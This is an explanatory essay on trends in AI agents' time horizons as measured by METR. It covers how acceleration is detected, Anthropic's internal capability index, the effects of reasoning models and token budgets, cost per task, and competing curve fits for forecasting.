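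The method also raised many false alarms, detecting an acceleration on average in 38% of simulated histories that had none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an acceleration is as likely as not beforehand and the method never misses a real one, there is still a 28% chance after an alarm that there was no acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag periods for closer study. On the real data, the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 they had set.

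The simulated accelerations were all changes of slope, so the experiment does not show how often the method would flag a step as an acceleration. The two-to-three-month figure also assumes many models and benchmarks. METR's chart gains only a few frontier points a year, and a single developer can contribute even fewer.

### A step or a new slope at Anthropic

The same question came up again in 2026 about a single company. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a new class of models larger than Opus. To put it on a trend line, the company introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that the AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

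Earlier Claude models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview was well above it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), an essay on the jump, estimates from Anthropic's chart that the score rose from about 153 to 161 in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports how much Anthropic's own estimate of the acceleration depended on the breakpoint:

| Breakpoint | Growth before (points a year) | Growth after | Ratio |
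|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by one model more than doubled the estimated acceleration, because so few models came after the break. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the new slope would last. Nine days after Mythos Preview, the company announced Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that was back on the old trend line. We would expect this if Mythos Preview was ahead because of its size and the underlying pace had not changed. The evidence is not conclusive, because nine days left little time to use Mythos Preview to improve Opus 4.7.

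Commentators at the time disagreed about whether Mythos Preview had broken the trend at all. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz relayed Ramez Naam's analysis that the model broke the trend for Claude models but not for the industry. On Naam's view, Claude had moved from behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Mowshowitz replied that Claude should be compared with earlier Claude models, which had the same weaknesses on these benchmarks, and that a break in their trend still matters for forecasts.

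By autumn, more data points were available. METR had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including scores for unreleased models. Three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the AECI grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR added the unreleased models.

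The public models alone were consistent with a jump at Mythos and the same slope before and after it. The unreleased models lie too high for that pattern, but they could still fit a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. The strongest objection to METR's figure is based on this possibility. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes a podcast on AI, reports Toby Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

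dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and reached a similar conclusion. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one matched the points quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased entries have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the faster rate. If they are versions of the same underlying models, as dprkay suspects, they add less new information than two separate models would.

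At the old pace of 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies a gain of about 29 points in the coming year, and a ratio of 1.4 implies about 22. The difference equals about half a year of progress at the old pace. The slope rises in all of these fits, so they differ mainly in the size of the increase.

METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly every version showed a speedup close to twofold. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because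 it covers more than the scatter of the scores, and it includes Ord's figure of 1.4.

Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements.

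The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has defended the estimate by arguing that METR based it mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the test scores were only the part left public. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but also that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A reader who trusts METR has reason to favour a figure closer to 2 than to 1.4, but the public scores alone are not enough to choose between them.

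METR lists reasons its figure could be too high or too low. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where progress may have sped up more than in other work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, and a low baseline would inflate the ratio. But some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has at times understated the growth in models' real-world impact.

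The slow baseline is central to nostalgebraist's reading, in which each company's slope roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. A chart of the frontier shows OpenAI's change and then Anthropic's, because OpenAI set most of the records after its slope changed and Anthropic caught up after its own did. On this reading, the two doublings don't compound into a fourfold speedup of the frontier. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's.

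METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Its central estimate is 80%, which is very uncertain, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The late-arrival account fits that earlier period best. That account cannot rest on reasoning models alone, because Anthropic released one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break.

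## What reasoning models add, and whether the comparison is fair

Reasoning models are trained differently from earlier models and also use far more computation on each task. METR's chart gives each model a single time horizon, so it can't separate the effects of training and computation. If newer models owed most of their lead to the extra computation, it would also account for part of the faster growth in horizons since 2024. In tests that give successive models the same amount of computation, the newer ones usually still do better, but the size of their lead and the doubling time both depend on how much computation is allowed.

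### How extra tokens turn into success

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it can apply more computation to a difficult problem only by writing more tokens. The text also stores intermediate results. In the running-total experiment, models that wrote out their working could add up many more numbers in a single turn. Longer working also lets a model check a result, or abandon a failed approach and try another. An agent can do the same with its tools, by running a program and changing the code when it fails.

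All of this requires the model to notice its mistakes and to have something else to try. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
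| Other | 1 | 1 |

A model that keeps repeating a failed command gains nothing from a larger budget. o1 rarely got stuck like this, although the comparison with other models is rough because o1's failures came from harder tasks. The improvement began before reasoning models. Kwa and colleagues saw models recover better from mistakes starting with GPT-4o, which was released four months before o1-preview. In one run, the older GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and never managed to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, made several bad edits to a file and then rewrote it from scratch.

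Longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 competition maths problems, with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens per problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, a higher effort setting made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra use 12% more tokens. Its score fell by 1.0 points, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. Combining three runs by consensus or majority vote made almost no difference. Using the answer key to pick the best run would have added 4.5 points, so the model sometimes produced a better answer that these methods failed to select.

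### Three changes that arrived together

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, a longer chain of thought changes what it writes before each answer or action, and a larger budget changes how long the evaluator lets it continue. Researchers can vary one without the others, for instance by turning off the long chain of thought in a model trained with reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as part of an attempt to estimate the gain from reasoning. It first fitted a curve showing how ordinary models' scores rise with the computation used in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. It then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training computation an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, and divided this by the amount the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart had used. For o1 and GPT-4o, the ratio was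 about nine on a set of hard science questions. Estimates for other pairs and tests varied widely, with about ten as a central figure.

Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computation used in training. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl likewise note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. According to Kwa and colleagues, training computation for leading models doubles every six to ten months, so a tenfold increase would normally take 20 to 33 months. On these tests, then, reasoning produced the equivalent of about two years of normal growth in computation within a few months, which should look like a step on a chart.

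Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking". Epoch AI assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, and found that the training and the extended thinking contributed about equally to the improvement. Since the two factors multiply, a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because even without extended thinking the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. It also found that about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no gain from reasoning, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken.

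METR also changed the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent, at the same time. Most of its older models ran in a simple loop, in which the model proposes one command and then sees the result. For o1, METR used a scaffold called Triframe, in which the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and scores all six twice. The scaffold then runs the command with the highest score. METR switched because o1 and o1-preview seemed to struggle with tools and feedback. Each of o1's actions therefore used more computation, both because the model reasoned at length and because the scaffold required extra proposals.

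Later tests suggest that the choice among good scaffolds matters little. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Across many resamplings of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code 50.7% of the time, effectively a tie, and GPT-5 did better in Codex 14.5% of the time. A poor match between model and scaffold can lower the result more. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at two hours and 42 minutes in its own scaffold, but at under an hour in a preliminary test with Codex. None of these tests ran GPT-4 in Triframe, which would show how much the switch helped o1.

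### One horizon is a point on a curve

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines a success rate as a property of the whole set-up, including the model, the procedure, the tasks, the information available, the software and the budget. Changing the budget produces a curve of results, and METR's published horizon is one point near its top.

METR checks that the point is near the top by recalculating the horizon as if it had stopped every run earlier, counting any run still unfinished at, say, 2 million tokens as a failure. It originally allowed 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 still seemed to be improving near the limit, so METR tried 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had 32 million, partly because its interface made the scaffold use more tokens per action, but the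 benefit of extra tokens was modest beyond 5 million.

These curves are imperfect. Some models don't submit an answer until the scaffold warns them that they are running out of tokens, so the curve stays flat while they work and then jumps at the end. An agent given a small budget may also work differently from one given a large budget but stopped early. Token counts can't be compared exactly between models because scaffolds and interfaces differ.

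On cybersecurity tasks, success rates keep rising up to much larger token budgets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave them up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the 80% horizon of the leading models at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

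Part of the explanation is that long tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, and found that the tokens required rise roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. But raising the limit 20-fold raised the horizon only sevenfold. The horizon should have risen about 20-fold if the limit were the only obstacle, so many of the longer tasks were still too hard.

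The contrast with METR's flatter curves probably has several causes. AISI's figures are 80% horizons on a different kind of work, and they include newer models. The difference in feedback may matter even more. In the cybersecurity runs described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the model got automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded, so it could keep trying until it did. METR's agents usually have to decide for themselves when a solution is good enough to submit.

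### What the choice of budget does to a trend line

METR (2026) reviews ways to measure ability and lists several rules for setting the budget. An evaluator can give every model the same amount, let each one run until its score levels off, or measure how much each needs to reach a given score.

Suppose an older model has a horizon of 30 minutes at 1 million tokens per attempt, and larger budgets don't lengthen it. A model released a year later has the same horizon at 1 million tokens, but its horizon rises to 60 minutes at 4 million and 120 minutes at 16 million, where it levels off.

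| Budget rule | Older model | Newer model | Doubling time | Forecast for a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens each | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | No growth | 30 minutes |
| 4 million tokens each | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 months | 2 hours |
| 16 million tokens each | 30 minutes | 120 minutes | 6 months | 8 hours |
| Until each levels off | 30 minutes | 120 minutes | 6 months | 8 hours |
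| At most 4 million tokens per hour of human work | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 months | 2 hours |

The last rule excludes the newer model's two-hour horizon because reaching it takes 8 million tokens per human hour. Giving each model tokens until its horizon stops growing produces the same trend as giving each 16 million, but doesn't show that the newer model needed 16 times as many tokens as the older one. If progress is measured by the tokens needed for a fixed result, there is none at a 30-minute horizon, which takes both models 1 million tokens. The models can't be compared this way at a two-hour horizon because the older one never reaches it.

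Comparing models at equal token counts is also different from comparing them at equal cost. If the price of a token fell by three quarters during the year, the money that bought 1 million tokens from the older model would buy 4 million from the newer one. If four times as many tokens doubled the newer model's horizon, a horizon that had not grown at equal tokens would have doubled at equal cost.

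AISI's data show the same effect in real models. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller. Both are far shorter than the 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026 with the smaller budget, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend.

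Comparing models on a small shared token budget can understate what newer models are able to do, because it leaves out anything they can do only with more tokens. A large shared budget includes those gains but doesn't show how many extra tokens they took.

### Two charges of unfairness

One objection is that METR's trend line partly measures how much evaluators and developers are willing to spend. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimates that over seven years AI systems came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, while the models themselves grew 4,000-fold.

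By a rough estimate, rising budgets account for some of the growth in METR's horizons since 2024, but less than half. In Ord's reading of METR's data, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 45 minutes at $10 per task and two hours at $240, so each doubling of spending added about 0.3 of a doubling to the horizon. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token limit added about 0.65. A 100,000-fold increase in budgets over seven years averages 2.4 doublings a year, which would lengthen horizons by 0.7 to 1.5 doublings a year. METR's horizons have grown by about four doublings a year since 2024.

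The estimate could be too low, because token use probably rose faster than average when reasoning models arrived. If it rose 15-fold at once, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking turned on, horizons would gain between 1.2 and 2.5 doublings. But this gain would happen only once, and forecasts depend more on the growth rate than on the level. So unequal budgets are a much bigger problem for the forecast if budgets have to keep growing than if reasoning models received a single large increase.

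The other objection is that the trend combines different kinds of models. The early points come from models that mainly learned to predict text, and the later ones from models that also had heavy reinforcement learning. Fitting a single line to both assumes that they belong to one process, whereas Epoch AI's best-predicting fit gave reasoning models a separate line. But the early models also differed from one another. GPT-2, for example, was not trained to follow instructions. A line through different kinds of systems can still describe how long a task the best system of each year could do, but it is much weaker evidence that the same forces will continue to drive growth.

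### Do older models gain from more tokens?

Defenders of the single trend line reply that a larger budget would hardly have helped the older models. METR set its limits high enough for success rates to level off, and GPT-4's tendency to repeat failed commands may explain why they leveled off. AISI and the security company Irregular also found that extra budget helped older models less than those released in November 2025.

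The AISI evidence addresses only part of the dispute, though. The oldest model in the cybersecurity data that McFadyen and colleagues use is o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. The data show that later reasoning models use large token budgets better than earlier ones, but not what GPT-4 could have done with 50 million tokens.

AlphaCode, a programming system from before the reasoning era that METR's review cites, is a clear counterexample. Its accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 tries per problem, and to over 30% with a million. An older system could therefore gain a great deal from extra computation if something could recognise a correct answer among its attempts. Without an automatic check, picking an answer by majority vote stops helping after a few hundred tries. The reply is reasonable for an agent that works through one long run and submits once, as on METR's tasks,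 but not for work where a test can check whether an attempt succeeded.

### Is using tokens well a skill?

Another reply is that using 10 million tokens productively is itself an ability, so the chart is right to count it. McFadyen and colleagues provide the best test. They ran three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in one simple scaffold with the same limits, between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. The tests covered software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, with or without being told whether each was right.

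With large budgets, the newer models usually scored higher. They solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably, and these gains mattered more than any saving in tokens. All the models had the same budget, so differences in budget cannot explain the higher scores. But the improvement holds only on average. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

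The skill shows mainly at large token budgets. Ord noticed in one of METR's charts that o1 did better than OpenAI's newer models, o3 and GPT-5, when tokens were scarce. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) similarly found that models' curves cross, so their ranking can reverse when the token limit changes.

However, some of the improvement from a larger budget does not reflect skill. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared agents with the crude method of starting over many times and keeping the best result. It rated each agent's best submission so far at every budget, using head-to-head comparisons as in chess ratings. After an agent had filled its working memory and summarised it a few times, its rating rose no faster than it would have with fresh starts, and often more slowly. Beyond that point, an evaluator could do as well by splitting the budget among several separate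 attempts.

*Infrathon* (2026) gives a more favourable result for long runs. Agents had to speed up the software that AI systems run on, either in one long run or in two or four shorter ones with the same total GPU time. The long run produced better results in nine of 12 comparisons. OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, but Claude did better with shorter runs on three. The benefit of a long run therefore depended on both the model and the task.

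### Horizons with the chain of thought switched off

Another way to compare old and new models on more equal terms is to stop them from writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (June 2026) measured time horizons with chain of thought switched off and found that they doubled roughly once a year, so models are also getting better at what they can do without written reasoning. But this growth is far slower than for METR's agents, which can reason and use tools. Their horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024.

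METR's agents gain about four doublings a year and models without written working gain one. The difference doesn't measure how much reasoning adds, because the two rates come from different tasks. Models without written working have to be tested on questions that can be answered at once, while METR's longer tasks require an agent to run commands, look at the results and revise its work.

A doubling can also mean different amounts of progress on different tasks, as the flat success curve for written job tasks showed. If b is the slope of the success curve and a model's ability rises by g a year on the same log-odds scale, its horizon grows by g/b doublings a year. Suppose models improve equally on two sets of tasks, with g at 1.2 for both. The horizon doubles every six months on a set where b is 0.6, but only once a year where b is 1.2.

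Even on identical tasks, the gains from chain of thought and from other progress would not add up separately. A long chain of thought helps a model more if it makes few mistakes per step, so improving a model's performance without chain of thought probably makes chain of thought more useful too. Switching it off may also put recent models at a disadvantage, since their developers trained them to rely on it. A cleaner experiment would run the same models on the same tasks with chain of thought switched on and off. Epoch AI's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two modes is close to this, but it covers only one model and uses short exam-style questions.

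### Comparisons at equal cost

A third reply to the charge of unfairness is that a forecast of what AI can do should use the best system available, whatever it costs. This is hard to dispute for questions of safety. AISI warns that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Someone planning an attack could pay for the extra tokens. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's cybersecurity runs cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

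A forecast of when AI will replace paid work must also account for the price of using AI. Ord estimated an hourly price from a METR chart of horizon against spending by dividing the cost of attempting a task at a given horizon by the hours the task takes a person. On the same chart, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour.

| Cost per hour of human work | At a cheaper point on the curve | Near its longest tasks |
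|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (90-minute tasks) |

At $350 an hour, o3 costs $525 for each attempt at a 90-minute task. It fails half the time, so each success costs about $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer. For GPT-5, the final increase from 45 minutes to two hours raised the cost per task about 25-fold. Ord concludes that hourly costs are probably rising along with horizons, and that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend.

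The evidence for this is moderate at best, as Ord says. The chart had only a few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were still estimates, which Ord suspects were several times too high. The expensive end of the curve is also a poor guide to what a sensible user would pay. Reasoning models are not always more expensive. At their cheapest points, Grok 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet both cost about 40 cents per human hour. Token prices can also fall, so a horizon that is too expensive when a model first reaches it may become affordable later.

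METR (2026) concedes that its time horizon doesn't fully specify a budget. This matters little while agents stop improving at a cost far below a human's, but it matters more if they are still improving when they reach that cost. METR therefore proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an agent makes more progress than a human and above which it makes less.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave several AI agents large budgets to improve on a record from March 2026. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, with horizons in the thousands of dollars, up to about $3,000.

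All four models can reason at length, and the measure counts everything each one spends, so the improvement from the older pair to the newer pair can't come only from a bigger budget. Experiments made up between 70% and 90% of the cost in most runs, so token prices hardly affected the result. However, the evidence comes from one problem and six runs, and METR cannot rule out that the developers had trained their models on that problem. Even the best agents' horizons were small compared with what people have spent on the contest.

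## Steady growth, faster growth or levelling off

Several curves fit METR's horizons about equally well but give very different forecasts. Some differ by ten months on when AI will first reach a month-long horizon, and by years on when it will reach much longer ones. Others level off before reaching a month. Forecasters therefore choose a curve mostly based on arguments about why AI improves.

### Four curves that fit equally well

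METR first estimates a horizon for each model and then draws a line through the horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the models' abilities, the difficulty of the tasks and the shape of the trend all at once, using item response theory:

log(p / (1 − p)) = cᵢ(θⱼ − dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the ability of AI j, dᵢ is the difficulty of task i, and cᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. On average, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task. Moss then fitted four curves for how ability changes with release date. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so if ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially.

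| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 95% range | 125-year horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
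| Saturating | Almost never | | Almost never | |

All four were about equally good at predicting results left out of the fit. The 125-year mark is a threshold for fully automated coding associated with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Going from one month to 125 years takes about ten and a half doublings, averaging 4.4 months each on the straight line and 2.4 months on the quadratic.

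Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. Fitting the data hardly changed the range Moss had assumed for that date, so the data contain almost no information about it. The power law could have bent either way, and an upward bend fitted the data better. This is evidence against growth that has been slowing all along, but not against an S-curve, which rises steeply before it levels off.

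The main fit left out the oldest models. A METR researcher suggested adding them, expecting that only the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would still fit well. When Moss added them, the four curves still scored about the same, although a single smooth curve fit the 2024 kink poorly. Moss warns that all the date ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

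Moss's other finding, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, is more doubtful. When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss got an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects this spread in difficulty, because they fit it to the results on all tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The statistician's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. In Moss's model, allowing for the spread delays the first month-long 80% horizon by 11 months on the quadratic curve and by 20 months on the straight line.

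### Growth made of S-curves

Ge and colleagues offer a reason to expect levelling off. In their account, models first improved because developers used more data and made the models larger, until the cost became prohibitive. Reasoning then took over as the source of growth, and it will level off too. They write the horizon h of a model released on date d as

h = γ₁ b(d) [1 + γ₂ r(d)]

where b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning. The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. Both b and r are S-curves of the form σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which grow exponentially at first, slow down after an inflection point, and then flatten out.

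A series of such curves can look like steady exponential growth. If, for example, each new technology eventually multiplied the horizon by 16 and a new one took off every two years, the horizon would double every six months on average. With only a few data points, the series could look like a straight line on a log chart. This growth continues only as long as new technologies keep arriving.

Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

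f(x) = σ(x − α) σ(x − 2α) … σ(x − kα)

Each factor grows like eˣ well before its inflection point, so the product of k such factors grows like e^(kx). A factor past its inflection point approaches 1 and adds little more growth. With three factors whose inflection points are at times 4, 8 and 12, the product's growth rate is about 3 at time 0, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.1 at time 14. Because growth in the theorem slows in stages, the theorem alone can't explain why horizons grew faster after 2024. The fitted formula can explain the faster growth because it includes a reasoning term that switches on with o1-preview.

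Fitting the formula to METR's data put the inflection point for the base model at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. A simpler fit, with one S-curve for the horizon as a whole, put the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

These dates have little support. The data cover 15 frontier models, the last from November 2025, more than six months before reasoning's inflection point. All six models released after the base model's inflection point are reasoning models, so the data don't show how base models alone would have developed. The two-part curve has six adjustable numbers, compared with two for METR's line, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the models they used to fit it.

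Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives the newest models most of the influence. A curve that puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162-minute horizon 10% too high is off by 16 minutes, while one that makes GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon three times too long is off by only 11. Once the errors are squared, the first counts more than twice as much as the second. METR's line minimises proportional errors instead, so it was bound to do worse on this test. The typical error was about 5 minutes for the single S-curve, 14 for the two-part S-curve and 18 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

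A more concrete problem with the single S-curve is that it implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. A curve of this kind reaches its inflection point at half its maximum height, and this one does so in June 2025. METR's original suite gave o3 a horizon of 94 minutes that April and GPT-5 a horizon of 138 minutes that August. When the paper appeared in February 2026, METR had already published an estimate of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. That estimate counts against the curve but is too uncertain to refute it, because its confidence interval started at one hour and 49 minutes.

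The preprint's title left open whether capabilities were increasing exponentially, and Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version is titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract cites the same S-curve fit. The evidence better supports leaving the question open than concluding that growth is not exponential.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that all exponential growth ends but argues against assuming that it will end just when somebody analyses it. For example, forecasters have repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it kept growing. The essay proposes that, if we know nothing about what drives a trend, we should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the AI trend would then last about another seven years, with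 only a 22% chance of changing within two.

But the answer depends on when the trend began. If the 2024 speed-up started a new trend, that trend was only about two years old when the essay appeared, and the same rule gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. The rule also doesn't predict whether growth would then slow down or speed up.

### A temporary burst from reinforcement learning

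The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown for a different reason. Reinforcement learning at first used a small part of the computation needed to train a model, so developers could increase it many times over while adding little to the total. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of computation on pre-training and one on reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning to ten units increases the total by only 9%. Raising it to 100 increases the total by a further 82%, and raising it to 1,000 then multiplies the total by 5.5. If each tenfold increase lengthens the horizon by a similar factor, growth is fast while the increases add little to the total. After that, growth is limited by how fast the developer can expand its total computing budget.

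The essay estimates that horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling every three and a half months, compared with 3.3-fold a year before 2024. Two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, or two years ahead of it. If growth then returned to the old pace, the long-run effect would be a step spread over two years rather than a lasting change in slope. The essay expects a further slowdown after 2030, when expanding computing at the current rate would cost trillions of dollars.

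This forecast assumes that reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up, and that its benefits came from using more computation rather than from better training problems or methods. Outsiders can't check either assumption. The forecast also assumes that no other source of progress takes over. The essay names several that might, including better scaffolds, models that keep learning after release, and AI that speeds up research. METR later found that AI assistance was driving most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which is a reason to take the last of these seriously.

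Commenters on the essay thought they already saw the slowdown in the 80% horizons. One described a flat stretch after GPT-4, a rapid rise, and then a return to the earlier slope after o3. Another noted that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon fell on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, even though its 50% horizon had jumped. But errors in the human times could produce the same pattern. METR expects such errors to lower the 80% horizons generally and raise the 50% horizons of the most capable models, so the gap between the two is weak evidence that the burst was ending.

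Even if growth slows as forecast, models might reach month-long tasks only slightly later. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, five doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At one doubling every three and a half months, counting from the model's release in November 2025, a model would reach a month in about May 2027. If the pace fell to one doubling every seven months at the end of 2026, a model would reach a month in about September 2027. The date for 125-year tasks would move much further, from mid-2030 to late 2033.

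### Why growth might be faster than exponential

If an AI could do tasks of any length that people can do, its horizon would have no limit. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some stage to reach that point. METR calls this a good argument.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposed a simple version of such growth in March 2025, in response to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. Together with a colleague, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo calculated that AI would then match people at nearly all mental work in 2028. If the first doubling takes D months, the time for infinitely many doublings is

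D(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10D

If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 70 months. The horizon values at the end of each doubling lie on a hyperbola, h = A/(t₀ − t)^q, where t₀ is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. The larger q is, the longer before t₀ the steep rise begins. For doublings that shorten by 10%, q is about 6.6.

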